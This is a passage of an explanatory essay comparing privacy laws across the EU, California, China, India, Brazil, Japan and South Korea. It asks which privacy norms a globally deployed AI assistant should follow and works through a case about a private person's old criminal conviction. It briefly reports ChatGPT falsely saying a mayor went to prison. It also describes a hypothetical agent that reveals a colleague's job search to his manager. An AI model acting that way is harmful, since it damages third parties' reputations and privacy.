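# Whose privacy norms should a globally deployed AI assistant follow?

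## How an assistant handles personal information, and three ways to choose its rules

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which produce text in response to what a user writes. They answer questions, draft letters and increasingly carry out tasks for users. A few companies offer assistants built on the same few models across most of the world, but privacy laws differ from place to place, even on basic matters. The IAPP, an international association of privacy professionals, counts 144 countries that had a data privacy law in January 2025. Stephanie Forbes, writing for the association, notes that Kenya treats the names of a person's children, parents and spouse as sensitive, while California, like most US states with a privacy law, generally does not protect information that is already public. A company that serves both places has to decide whose norms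 its assistant will follow.

Suppose a user in one country asks an assistant whether a named private person in another country has a criminal conviction. The person does, and an accurate newspaper report of it from fifteen years ago is still online. The person has never held public office or used the assistant. The user gives no reason for asking, and could just as easily be a landlord, a journalist or a jealous ex-partner. The company that runs the assistant may well be based in a third country.

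The case raises a legal question and an ethical one. The legal question is what the company must do, which depends on which countries' statutes bind it and how those statutes treat old convictions and published news. Answering it would not settle the ethical question of what the assistant should treat as private. A law that leaves public information unprotected permits the assistant to repeat the newspaper report but gives it no reason to do so. OpenAI has chosen a stricter rule than such a law requires. Its *Model Spec* (2025) is a behaviour specification, a document in which a developer states how its model should behave, and it instructs OpenAI's models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people even when the information is somewhere online. (OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision of the document and list no changes to privacy.)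 A law can also be too strict, since a government can forbid the disclosure of facts that its citizens have good reason to know.

### The basic terms

Personal data is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, though statutes differ on borderline cases. This definition is close to the one in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Each EU country has a public body, called a data protection authority, that enforces the GDPR, and these authorities coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB interprets the definition broadly, so that information can relate to a person even if it is wrong or exists only in encoded form inside a machine. Inferences also count. Jennifer Dickey, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, gives the example of an AI system that predicts someone's health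 condition from their shopping, a prediction that European regulators treat as health data.

Much of the difficulty in the conviction case arises because the data subject, the person the information is about, is not the user. The data subject signed no terms of service, saw no privacy notice and may never learn that anybody asked. Dickey points out that rights such as access and deletion take effect only once a company recognises someone as a data subject, and companies generally have no duty to guess whom their systems might affect.

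Sensitive data is personal data, such as a person's health or religion, that a law protects more strictly than other kinds. The GDPR prohibits processing such data, with a limited set of exceptions. A public-interest exception permits the use or publication of personal data because the public benefits, as in journalism. Such an exception presumably covered the newspaper in the conviction case, but legal systems differ on whether it also covers an assistant that repeats the story fifteen years later.

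### Four ways an assistant handles personal data

The first is training, in which a developer adjusts a language model's millions or billions of numerical parameters until the model predicts text well. Much of that text comes from web scraping, the automated collection of public pages. The EDPB names news outlets among the usual sources, so the fifteen-year-old article may well be in the training set. Personal data can then remain "absorbed" in the parameters, as the EDPB puts it, in a mathematical form from which someone may later be able to extract it.

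Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers have overrated the danger of models repeating their initial training text word for word, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. If they are right, a single local news report probably leaves little that a user could retrieve verbatim. But a model that retains little about a person can still give a confident, false answer about them. TechSpot reported that ChatGPT had said Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was actually the whistleblower. A rule for the conviction case therefore also has to cover false claims that someone was convicted.

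Companies also store what users say about other people. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the prompt "is my grandmother entitled to rent protection" as an example of family information that passes into cloud storage, where courts in many jurisdictions may be able to demand it. Similarly, a landlord who mentions an applicant's conviction puts that information on a company's servers. In September 2025, according to Mireshghallah and Li, Anthropic extended its retention of consumer conversations from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out of training, and Google's default for Gemini was 18 months. OpenAI trained by default on the conversations of free and Plus users. What one user says about a third party can therefore become training data for the next model.

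The conviction case most obviously involves answering questions about other people. An assistant with web search can find the article, read it while composing the answer and repeat its contents, without having memorised anything. Mireshghallah and Li show ChatGPT's deep research feature, which searches many pages before it answers, finding the name of an individual's pet cat in a comment in a web page's code. They put the cost of gathering scattered facts about a person this way at under a dollar per task. The conviction was already public, in that anyone could have gone through the newspaper's archive. But the effort that took may have been most of the person's protection, and an assistant removes nearly all of that effort.

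Finally, an assistant can act as an agent, with access to a user's email, files and calendar and permission to do things there. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that drafts a message to John's manager and mentions that John is talking to other companies about a job. Nobody had asked about John, but the assistant took information it had for one purpose and used it where it could hurt him. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) explains why this is harder to police than conversation. When a model only answered questions, a company could enforce privacy at one point, the final answer. An agent also discloses information through the searches it runs, the data it passes to other software, the notes it writes to memory and the messages it exchanges with other agents. Memory can carry a fact from one session into another and, in a badly separated system,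 to a different user. An agent sorting rental applications for the landlord could search the applicant's name, find the old conviction, save it and mention it in an email to the building's co-owner, even though the landlord never asked about convictions.

European regulators divide the handling of personal information into slightly different stages. Their ChatGPT taskforce's 2024 report, which the law firm Philip Lee summarises, lists five: collecting training data, filtering it, training, prompts and output, and training on prompts. The list has no separate stage for agents.

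### Where a developer can build in a norm

A company can apply a privacy norm at several points between collecting data and showing the user an answer. Only some of these points allow the norm to vary from one user to another.

The earliest is the selection of training data. A developer can leave out whole sources or strip personal details from the text before training begins. *GroupGPT* (2026), a paper on assistants for group chats, lists such cleaning alongside "unlearning", which covers methods for removing particular material from a model after training. Everyone who uses the resulting model shares these choices, so if the newspaper's archive goes in, it goes in for users in both Nairobi and Oslo. To vary the selection by the user's country, the company would have to build a separate model for each region. It can more easily vary the selection by the country of the people the data is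 about. Mireshghallah and Li note that when the EU forced X, the social network whose data feeds the assistant Grok, to delete data it had illegally processed between May and August 2024, the deletion covered only European users.

The developer next trains the model's behaviour, rewarding some kinds of answer and discouraging others, until the model declines, for example, to give out a private person's home address. All users again share the resulting parameters, but the model need not treat them all the same way. A developer can train it to respond one way when the conversation indicates a user in Germany and another way when it indicates one in Texas. How reliably such a rule would hold is uncertain. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can never cover all possible behaviour, and that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended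 reasons and then go wrong in new situations. A model that learned to refuse from mostly American examples may not refuse a similar question asked in Thai about somebody in Bangkok.

Run-time instructions are the most flexible of these tools. The company, or a business that builds on its model, adds text to the conversation that the user normally does not see, and that text can differ by country, product or individual user. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. No run-time message can override a "root" rule, whereas OpenAI can vary "system" rules by product or by user traits such as age. Its rule on people's privacy is a root rule. For its consumer products, OpenAI has also promised that localization will not override any rule above the lowest level, "guideline", except to comply with the law. The privacy rule can still produce different answers, because whether information is private "depends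 in part on context", according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes local adaptation of a single global model, with a pilot for students in Estonia. Where a law requires ChatGPT to omit something, the company promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

An output filter is a separate program that inspects the model's text on its way to the user and blocks or rewrites it. In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to produce certain names, including "David Mayer" and Brian Hood, and a report reproduced in the AI Incident Database traced this to a hard-coded filter. Simon Willison (2024) observed that the filter affected only the consumer apps, and developers who used OpenAI's models through its programming interface still got the names. Nothing technical prevents a company from varying a filter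 by country as well as by product. Blocking a name also blocks answers about everyone who shares it and every subject connected with them. One of the blocked names belonged to Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert who had written about using the GDPR to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* infers that OpenAI dealt with his request by blocking the name, which is plausible, though the article includes no confirmation from OpenAI. If so, a request under one region's law changed what users saw in every region. For agents, a filter on the final answer comes too late, because the agent has already sent the name out in a search query.

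The last point is the decision to offer a product or feature in a country. A company can withhold memory, web search or access to email in one market and release it in another. Sometimes a government intervenes. According to CPO Magazine, Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023 over data privacy concerns. Availability depends almost by definition on the user's location, and restricting it does little for data subjects. During Italy's ban, a user in France could still ask ChatGPT about people in Rome.

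### Three policies

Any rule that varies by place needs a connecting factor, the fact that decides which country's norms apply. In the conviction case, the candidates include the user's location, the data subject's location, the place where the newspaper published the story and the company's seat, which may be in four different countries. Some of these facts are much easier to establish than others. A company can usually estimate a user's location from the network connection or the account, but it may know only the data subject's name, which dozens of people may share.

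A company could respond to the disagreement between countries by adopting a single norm set, which applies the same privacy norms to every user and data subject. The appeal is equal treatment, since nobody gets less protection or less information because of where they live. In the conviction case, the assistant would give the same answer whichever two countries were involved, but the company would still have to decide whether the assistant should disclose the conviction or refuse.

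Localization varies the norms by place. The argument for it is that societies balance privacy and openness differently, and a foreign company should not overrule them. In this case, the outcome depends on whose location determines the rules. If it is the user's, a user in a permissive country learns of the conviction and a user in a strict one does not. If it is the data subject's, both users get the same answer about this person, but might get a different one about someone in another country.

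Under the strictest-regime rule, an assistant may do only what every relevant legal system allows, wherever the user is. A company that follows the rule does not have to worry that an answer lawful in one country breaks the law of another, and no data subject loses protection because the question came from abroad. The rule's strictness depends on which countries count as relevant. If only countries with a link to the request count, the assistant may reveal the conviction when both the user's law and the data subject's law permit it. If every country where the company does business counts, a prohibition in any one of them keeps the conviction from everyone, including users in the data subject's own town who could read about it in the newspaper's archive.

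## What counts as personal and sensitive data in seven legal systems

Under any of the three policies, a company needs to know which information its chosen norms protect. The EU, China, Brazil, Japan and South Korea each have a general data protection statute in force. India has enacted one, but its main duties don't start until May 2027. The United States has no general federal statute, so this section uses California's Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) as the American example. These laws largely agree on what personal data is, but differ more on when a company may use it and most on which kinds need extra protection.

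### The definition of personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data broadly, as information about anyone who can be identified by a name, an online identifier, a location or a combination of physical, economic or cultural traits. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) of 2021 and Brazil's general data protection law (LGPD) of 2018 have almost the same definition. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act) covers any data about an individual who is identifiable by it or in relation to it, but only in digital form. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also includes information that a company could reasonably link to a household, even if the company doesn't know which member it concerns.

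Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) are somewhat narrower. Information that does not identify anyone by itself counts as personal data only when a company can *easily* combine it with other information to identify someone. Lawmakers wrote this test when people had to combine scattered facts themselves. An assistant with web search makes many more combinations easy, so the test may now cover more information than it did a few years ago.

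The laws also differ on the dead. The Japanese and Korean definitions cover only living people, and the GDPR leaves rules about the dead to EU member states. China's law lets close relatives see, correct and delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate purposes, unless the person arranged otherwise. An assistant that discusses someone's late father could therefore come under data protection law in China but not in Japan.

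California has gone furthest in applying the definition to AI models. The California Legislature's *AB 1008* (2024) amended the CCPA so that personal information can exist in "abstract digital" formats, as quoted in The National Law Review's *California Amends CCPA to Cover Neural Data*. The statute's examples include AI systems capable of outputting personal information. In the EU, whether a trained model contains personal data depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data.

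### When a company may use personal data

In the EU, a company needs a legal ground before it collects, stores or discloses personal data. The European Union lists six grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR:

- the data subject's consent
- a contract with the data subject
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests, such as a threat to life
- a task in the public interest or under official authority
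- the legitimate interests of the company or a third party, unless the data subject's interests or rights override them

Few of these grounds help when a user asks about a stranger. In the conviction case, the data subject has not consented and has no contract with the company, and normally nobody's life depends on the answer. That leaves legitimate interests, which the EDPB's 2024 opinion accepts can support the development and use of an AI model. The company has to identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and weigh the interest against the data subject's rights. The result would be very different for a landlord, a journalist and a jealous ex-partner, and the assistant may not know which of them is asking.

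Brazil has ten legal grounds for processing personal data, including legitimate interests and the protection of credit, which is not a separate ground in the GDPR. South Korea also recognises legitimate interests, but requires the company's interest to clearly outweigh the data subject's rights, whereas in the EU the company's interest prevails unless those rights override it.

Neither China nor India has a general legitimate-interests ground. Article 13 of China's PIPL allows processing with consent, for a contract or staff management, for legal duties, in emergencies, for news reporting in the public interest, and, within reason, for information that is already lawfully public. India's Act requires either consent or one of nine "legitimate uses", which mostly concern the state, courts, emergencies and employment, and do not include performing a contract. Unless an exemption for published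 information applies, a company would struggle to find a legal ground in India for answering a stranger's question about a private person.

Japan and California regulate personal information without starting from a list of grounds. In Japan, a company has to specify its purpose for using personal information and keep to it, and it generally needs consent to pass data from its databases to a third party. California lets companies collect and use information if they give notice and keep the use proportionate, and residents can object to its sale. California's approach works reasonably well for a customer who sees the notice, but much less well for the person in the conviction case, who never saw one.

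### The sensitive lists

The table shows which kinds of data each law classes as sensitive. "Separate rules" means the law has special provisions for the data but does not list it as sensitive. The Indian column shows the new Act, although its main duties have not yet taken effect.

| | EU (GDPR) | California (CCPA) | China (PIPL) | India (DPDP Act) | Brazil (LGPD) | Japan (APPI) | South Korea (PIPA) |
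|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Yes | Yes | Yes | No list | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | No list | Yes | Yes, as "creed" | Yes, as "belief" |
| Political opinion | Yes | No | Not named | No list | Yes | Yes, as "creed" | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | Yes | Yes | In guidance only | No list | Under "sex life" | No | Under "sex life" |
| Criminal record | Separate rules | No | In guidance only | No list | No | Yes | Yes |
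| Finances | No | Account details with access codes | Financial accounts | No list | No | No | No |
| Precise location | No | Yes | Yes | No list | No | No | No |
| Immigration status | No | Yes | Not named | No list | No | No | No |
| Neural data | Not named | Yes | Not named | No list | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Children's data | Separate rules | Under 16 | Under 14 | Separate rules (under 18) | Separate rules | No | Separate rules (under 14) |

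Classifying data as sensitive has very different consequences from one country to another. The GDPR's ban on using sensitive data has ten exceptions, and legitimate interests is not among them. Brazil also excludes legitimate interests, along with credit protection, as grounds for using sensitive data. China requires a specific purpose, real necessity and strict safeguards, plus separate consent where consent is the legal basis. Japan generally requires consent before a company acquires the information, and South Korea requires separate consent or a statute that permits the use.

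California's list of sensitive data is longer than the EU's in several respects, but its protection is much weaker. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a business has to provide a link titled "Limit the Use of My Sensitive Personal Information". Until a resident uses the link, the business may keep using the data. After that, it may use the data only for purposes that the statute permits, unless the resident later consents to more.

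The table omits some entries. The GDPR also lists ethnic origin, trade union membership, genetic data and biometric data that a company uses to identify someone. Japan lists social status and having been the victim of a crime. California's list, according to Revision Legal, another law firm, includes the contents of a person's mail, email and text messages unless the business is the intended recipient. Every message an assistant reads in a user's inbox may therefore be sensitive data about both the sender and the user, whatever the message is about.

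### Finances, location and political opinion

The EU's list of sensitive data mainly covers traits for which people have suffered discrimination or persecution. It descends from a 1981 Council of Europe treaty, Convention 108, which singled out racial origin, political opinions, religious and other beliefs, health, sexual life and criminal convictions, but not financial information such as bank balances. Brazil and South Korea largely follow the European approach.

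Article 28 of China's PIPL defines sensitive information as information whose leak or illegal use could easily harm someone's dignity or seriously endanger their person or property. Its examples include financial accounts and location tracking, which can expose a person to fraud and stalking. California's list combines personal traits, such as religion and health, with data that could be misused, such as passport numbers, account numbers with their access codes, and location precise enough to place someone within a radius of 1,850 feet (about 560 metres).

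California's entry on finances mostly covers access to accounts, not wealth. A user's card number with its security code is sensitive, but a neighbour's salary or unpaid debts are not. China's wording is broader, and guidance published by its cybersecurity standards committee in 2024 also lists credit information. An assistant that declined to discuss anyone's finances would be treating more information as sensitive than any country in the table does.

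Data marked "no" in the table is not on that legal system's sensitive list, but other rules can still limit how companies use it. In the EU, location and bank records are still personal data, so a company needs a legal ground for using them. South Korea has separate statutes on location and credit information, and the location statute generally requires consent.

California and China do not list political opinion as sensitive data. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a demonstration and asks an assistant to name the people in it and describe their politics. The descriptions of their politics are sensitive data in the EU, Brazil and South Korea, and probably in Japan, where regulators interpret "creed" as covering both thought and faith. In California, the rules on sensitive data would apply only because of other features of the request, such as face recognition. China's definition is open-ended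 and based on harm, so it could cover political opinion even though the statute does not name it.

Only California's list includes immigration status and neural data. An analysis of the statute by California Assembly staff lists citizenship and immigration status alongside ethnic origin and religion. The California Legislature's *SB 1223* (2024) added neural data, meaning measurements of activity in a person's central or peripheral nervous system. The change took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill expanding definition of sensitive personal information to include neural data*. Elsewhere, a brain recording could still qualify as health or biometric data, depending on what it reveals and how a company uses it.

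Most of these laws have separate rules for children. When an online service relies on consent to process a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's consent if the child is under 16, though member states can lower the age to 13. India's Act treats everyone under 18 as a child, requires verifiable parental consent, and prohibits tracking and targeted advertising, with some exceptions. China treats all personal information about a child under 14 as sensitive, even a favourite football team. Californian regulations have done the same since January 2026 for children whom a business knows to be under 16.

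### How the laws class criminal records

For the conviction case, the row on criminal records matters most, and the laws treat these records in at least three ways. The GDPR does not include convictions in its special categories but covers them in Article 10. A company may process them only under the control of official authority, or where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A company with a legitimate interest therefore also needs a law that permits the disclosure. Since that can be national law, the answer can differ between Italy and Sweden.

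Criminal convictions are sensitive data in Japan and South Korea. Japan's statute lists them, and a government decree extends the protection to arrests and other criminal proceedings. South Korea adds criminal records by presidential decree. China's statute does not mention criminal records, but the 2024 guidance includes them among its examples.

California and Brazil do not class convictions as sensitive, and neither does India's Act. But California's rules on background checks generally bar screening companies from reporting convictions more than seven years old. If the landlord in the conviction case ordered a report on a Californian applicant, it would normally omit the fifteen-year-old conviction. Whether those rules would ever apply to a general-purpose assistant is uncertain, but a landlord who can get the same fact from a chatbot can avoid the limit. Someone who read only the CCPA's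 list of sensitive data would not learn that the limit exists.

A developer could defensibly treat convictions as sensitive everywhere, as Japan and South Korea do. That would not by itself decide the case, because both countries also have exceptions, including for the press and for some public information, that could cover the newspaper report.

### India's missing list

India's Act has no separate category for sensitive data, so a person's blood test results and religion get the same basic protection as their shoe size. The government can consider how sensitive data is when it decides which companies must meet extra duties, such as appointing a data protection officer and commissioning audits, but those duties depend on the company rather than on the particular piece of information.

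This departure was deliberate. A 2019 bill would have classed health, finances, sexual orientation, religious or political belief, and caste or tribe as sensitive. The government's 2022 draft dropped the category, and Parliament enacted the law without it in 2023. One argument for dropping it is that a list is only a crude guide to harm, which depends on who learns the information and what they do with it. A home address is on none of the six lists in the table, but for someone hiding from a violent partner it may matter more than anything that is. Without a list, though, the most dangerous information gets no automatic extra protection, so its safety depends on how well the general rules work.

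India still has a list of sensitive data. Rules from 2011 under its Information Technology Act cover passwords, financial information such as card details, health, sexual orientation, medical records and biometrics. The DPDP Act repeals the provision behind those rules, but the repeal takes effect only in May 2027, when most of companies' duties under the Act begin. The government set this timetable in rules issued in November 2025, which brought in the definitions and the new Data Protection Board first and the registration of "consent managers" after a year. Health information will therefore lose its status as sensitive data in May 2027.

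Caste shows the risk of borrowing another region's list. A surname can suggest a person's caste to an Indian user, and revealing it can affect marriage, housing and work. None of the lists names caste, although "ethnic origin" in Europe or "social status" in Japan might cover some cases. An assistant trained to recognise only the GDPR's categories could have no reason for caution when a landlord in Chennai asks what community an applicant comes from.

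### Inferred traits

Assistants often produce information that nobody gave them. For example, a model can guess from a reading list, a shopping history or a photograph that someone is ill, gay or religious. These laws generally treat a guess about an identifiable person as personal data, but they differ on whether a guess about a sensitive trait counts as sensitive data.

EU law goes furthest. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice considered a rule that had an anti-corruption body publish officials' declarations online, including the names of their spouses or partners. A partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, and the court held that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait fall under the special rules. In 2024 it held that customers' orders of pharmacy medicines are health data, even when the medicines need no prescription and the customer may be buying for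 someone else. That reasoning supports the regulators' view that a prediction of illness from someone's shopping is also health data.

Under the European approach, a ban meant for a few kinds of data can start to cover ordinary conversation, because almost anything can reveal something sensitive if the reader knows enough. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, and a restaurant booking may suggest religion. PYMNTS's *European Commission to Propose New Limitations to GDPR Rules* (2025) describes a leaked Commission draft that narrowed the data "entitled to enhanced protection". It would have limited most of the special categories to data that directly reveal a trait. The Commission left that change out of its formal proposal, so the wide interpretation stands.

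Japan takes almost the opposite view. Under its regulator's guidelines, information that only allows someone to guess at a protected trait is not sensitive. The guidelines give the example of a record of buying or borrowing books about religion. If an assistant infers from a bookshop receipt that a man is probably a Buddhist, it is handling sensitive data under the European interpretation, but the receipt is ordinary personal information under the Japanese guidelines. The guidelines are less clear about whether the assistant's own statement that he is a Buddhist would be sensitive.

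Article 11 of Brazil's LGPD extends the rules on sensitive data to processing that reveals such data and may harm the data subject, so a harmless inference can fall outside them. In a 2024 decision, South Korea's regulator treated advertising categories that Meta had derived from users' likes and clicks, including categories about religion and sexuality, as sensitive data.

California's definition of personal information expressly includes inferences that a company draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics or attitudes. People can limit the use of their sensitive information, but this right does not apply when a business handles the information without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a person. The National Law Review notes that the definition of neural data leaves out information inferred from non-neural sources. A headset's measurement of a user's brain activity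 is therefore neural data. If a chatbot guesses from a user's typing that they are anxious, that guess is not neural data, though it may well count as health information.

A privacy norm that lists forbidden topics would miss much of what these laws cover. To follow the European rule, an assistant has to notice when a seemingly harmless answer reveals a trait nobody mentioned. Under the Brazilian rule, it also has to judge whether the answer could cause harm. The assistant therefore needs to understand local life as well as the statute, because a surname or neighbourhood that reveals someone's religion in Belfast may not reveal it in Osaka.

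### Whose data each law reaches

A law's territorial clause defines the connection that makes the law apply. Article 3 of the EU's GDPR sets out two main connections, neither of which depends on the data subject's citizenship. If a company has an establishment in the EU, the law covers processing in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever the processing takes place and wherever the data subject lives. If a company has no establishment there, the law covers its processing of data about people who are in the EU when it does so to offer them goods or services or to monitor their behaviour there.

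The GDPR can protect a data subject in Peru when an assistant company's Irish subsidiary serves a user in France. Its reach is less clear when a user in Texas asks about someone in Rome and the company has no European establishment involved. The data subject is in the EU, but the company was offering its service to the Texan. Whether the GDPR applies could depend on whether the search amounts to monitoring, or on how closely the answer relates to the service the company also sells in Italy. The clause on offering services and monitoring is easier to apply to a shop's customers than to the strangers an assistant's users ask about.

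Several Asian laws raise the same difficulty. China's law reaches companies abroad that handle the data of people in China to provide them with products or services, or to analyse or assess their behaviour. Japan's covers foreign businesses that handle the information of people in Japan in connection with supplying goods or services to people there. India's new Act covers processing abroad in connection with offering goods or services to people in India, but has no equivalent of the monitoring rule. Each law fairly clearly covers a local user's own data, but it is much less clear that it covers a local person whose name a foreigner types into an assistant.

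Brazil's clause is the easiest to apply to the conviction case. The LGPD covers processing in Brazil, data collected in Brazil, and processing whose purpose is either to offer goods or services there or to handle the data of people located there. A deliberate search for information about someone in São Paulo seems to have that last purpose, wherever the user is. South Korea's statute has no such general clause, but its regulator published guidelines in 2024 that apply the law to foreign companies when they serve people in Korea, process data in ways that affect people in Korea, or have an establishment there.

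California's privacy law, the CCPA, protects the state's residents, even while they are travelling. It covers for-profit businesses that operate in California and exceed certain thresholds of revenue or data volume, which would usually include an assistant company with California users. Protection depends on where the data subject lives, and the user's location makes little difference. In principle, this makes the law well suited to protecting third parties whom users mention, but the company may not know that those people live in California.

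These laws put little burden on the user. The GDPR exempts a private individual's "purely personal or household" activity, and China, India and Brazil have similar exemptions. The statutes in Japan and California bind businesses, and South Korea's is aimed at people and organizations that process data for their work. A jealous ex-partner who searches for someone's conviction is therefore mostly outside these laws, and the duties fall on the company that supplies the answer.

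### Amendments under way

The largest pending change is in the EU. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. Lexgo, a Belgian legal news site, describes the package's proposed definition of personal data as an "entity-relative" test. Information would not be personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another company could. If a business replaced the names in its customers' conversations with codes before sharing them with an AI developer, the developer might have been able to treat the conversations as anonymous.

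Supporters had a reasonable reply to the charge that this would severely weaken the law. According to an analysis published by the IAPP, the proposed wording largely repeated existing rulings of the Court of Justice. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, still opposed it in a joint opinion of 10 February 2026. They wanted a definition that "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", according to the IAPP. The member states sided with them, and that month the Council of the EU (2026), where national governments negotiate, circulated a compromise text without the new definition.

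The Council of the EU settled its position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data, clarifies the grounds for using personal data in AI training, and allows some use of sensitive data for training and for biometric verification. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The European Parliament still had to agree its own position before final negotiations could begin, so the GDPR of 2016 remained the law.

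The AI exception is narrower than that description suggests, at least in the Commission's version. According to a note by the Council of the EU, it would apply only where a company does not aim to process sensitive data but some remains in the system anyway. LexBlog (2025) lists conditions such as taking measures throughout the system's life to avoid collecting the data and removing any that remains. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the proposal requires the company to keep the data out of the system's outputs. The exception would excuse a developer whose training set contains a stranger's diagnosis, but it would not let the assistant disclose it. It would not cover the conviction, because convictions come under Article 10 and the exception concerns Article 9.

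The Commission would also give people an unconditional right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests to develop or run AI. This right could be valuable to users, but people who have never used the assistant and don't know their name is in its training data are unlikely to exercise it.

Japan has moved faster. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026) reports that the upper house enacted a revision of the APPI on 10 July 2026. Companies will be able to use personal data, including sensitive data, for statistics and AI development without the data subject's consent. Reports differ on whether they must first remove identifying details. RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, reports that the data must be in a form that does not identify anyone. しんぶん赤旗, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, says in *個人情報侵害に道* (2026) that companies may pass on medical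 histories under real names.

The party's account is probably closer to the truth, although it voted against the bill and had every reason to present it as unfavourably as possible. Japanese law already let companies share properly anonymised data without consent, so an exception limited to such data would have achieved little. The safeguards in the draft rules also make more sense for identifiable data. Rijo (2026), in *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*, reports that companies would have to list each data-sharing deal under the exception on a public web page and name both parties. The rules were still in draft in October.

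As in the EU, the change mainly concerns the data that goes into a model. The exception does not obviously cover an assistant that tells a user about a named person's illness, because the assistant is not producing statistics. According to a later RYT9 report, Japan's government plans to amend its economic security law in 2027 so that holders of large datasets must notify the government before they share sensitive personal data, including location, biometrics and medical history. Japan would then treat location as sensitive for national security but not under its main privacy law.

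In the United States, the main argument is about whether a national standard should replace state privacy laws. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) covers a June hearing on the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill that would set such a standard. Supporters said small businesses struggled to follow 22 different state privacy laws. Critics said the bill would weaken the stronger state laws. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) describes the bill as a proposed American alternative to European regulation. Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026* (2026), from a company that sells compliance software, counts 49 federal privacy bills by September.

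Congress has passed no general privacy statute, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. California's definition of personal information is not about to change either. The California Legislature's *SB 435* (2025) would have altered the exemptions, but in August 2026 a committee kept the bill from advancing.

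## Exceptions for journalism, the public interest and published information

Without exceptions, data protection law would prevent ordinary newspaper reporting, because a reporter can't realistically get a fraudster's consent before writing about the fraud. Most countries with a data protection statute therefore exempt the press, though India does not. Many also protect information less once it is public, and some restore part of the protection as the information ages. In the conviction case, these exceptions matter at least as much as the lists of sensitive data, because the assistant would be repeating an accurate newspaper report.

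### Journalism

Article 85 of the GDPR requires EU member states to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. Where necessary, they must exempt journalism and academic, artistic and literary expression from large parts of the regulation. These exemptions can cover Article 10, which restricts the use of data about criminal convictions.

States write their own exemptions, which vary. In Sweden, the constitutional laws on press freedom and freedom of expression take priority over the GDPR, and a website can get their protection with a publishing certificate. *EU Data Protection Rules*, a note in a Lund University journal, describes how companies with a certificate publish people's addresses, dates of birth and car details online without their consent. Austria used to exempt media companies' journalism from almost all of the GDPR. Its Constitutional Court struck down that exemption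 in December 2022 because it favoured journalism in every case without weighing it against data protection.

The meaning of "journalistic purposes" is a matter of EU law, and for years the European Court of Justice interpreted it very widely. In the *Satamedia* case, two Finnish companies had gathered public tax records on about 1.2 million people, which they published in a newspaper and through a text-message service. Customers who texted a person's name and municipality received details of that person's income and assets. The European Court of Justice (2008) held that all of this could be journalism if its sole object was "the disclosure to the public of information, opinions or ideas". The text-message service closely resembles an AI assistant answering questions about strangers.

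The court later applied the same test to a private individual, Sergejs Buivids, a Latvian who had filmed police officers inside a station and put the video on YouTube. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court accepted in 2019 that his upload could be journalism, and left the Latvian court to decide whether his only purpose had been to inform the public.

The Finnish companies eventually lost. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court found in 2009 that publishing the whole database was not journalism. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, held that the resulting ban did not violate freedom of expression.

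In July 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed its own test in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB*, a case whose facts were close to those of the conviction case. The claimant was a man with a criminal conviction from January 2011. Lexbase, a database that sells access to Swedish court judgments, kept the judgment against him online until February 2024, although he had asked the company to erase it. He sued for 300,000 kronor (about €26,000), and the company relied on its publishing certificate.

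The court ruled that Sweden could not exempt anything from the GDPR beyond the four kinds of expression in Article 85, or leave the man with only a defamation claim. It also ruled that journalism requires a publisher to aim to inform the public, follow the profession's ethical rules, edit the material or at least apply an editorial policy, and verify the facts before publishing. A publisher can charge money or write about convictions and still qualify. Lexbase seemed to fail because anyone who paid could read the unedited judgments, but the Swedish court must decide.

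The news-reporting ground in Article 13 of China's PIPL also covers media scrutiny of officials and companies, translated as "public opinion supervision" in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*. The use must stay "within a reasonable scope". The wording does not limit this ground to newspapers, but other Chinese rules require a licence to provide online news about public affairs, so an assistant company without one would have trouble relying on the ground.

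Brazil's LGPD does not apply to processing that is exclusively journalistic or artistic. Japan exempts broadcasters, newspapers, news agencies and people who report for a living, as long as they use the information for reporting, which its statute defines as informing a large, unspecified number of people of objective facts. An assistant that tells one user about one stranger does not obviously fit that definition. South Korea exempts the press from most of its statute's duties when the press gathers and uses information for its own reporting.

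### India's missing exemption

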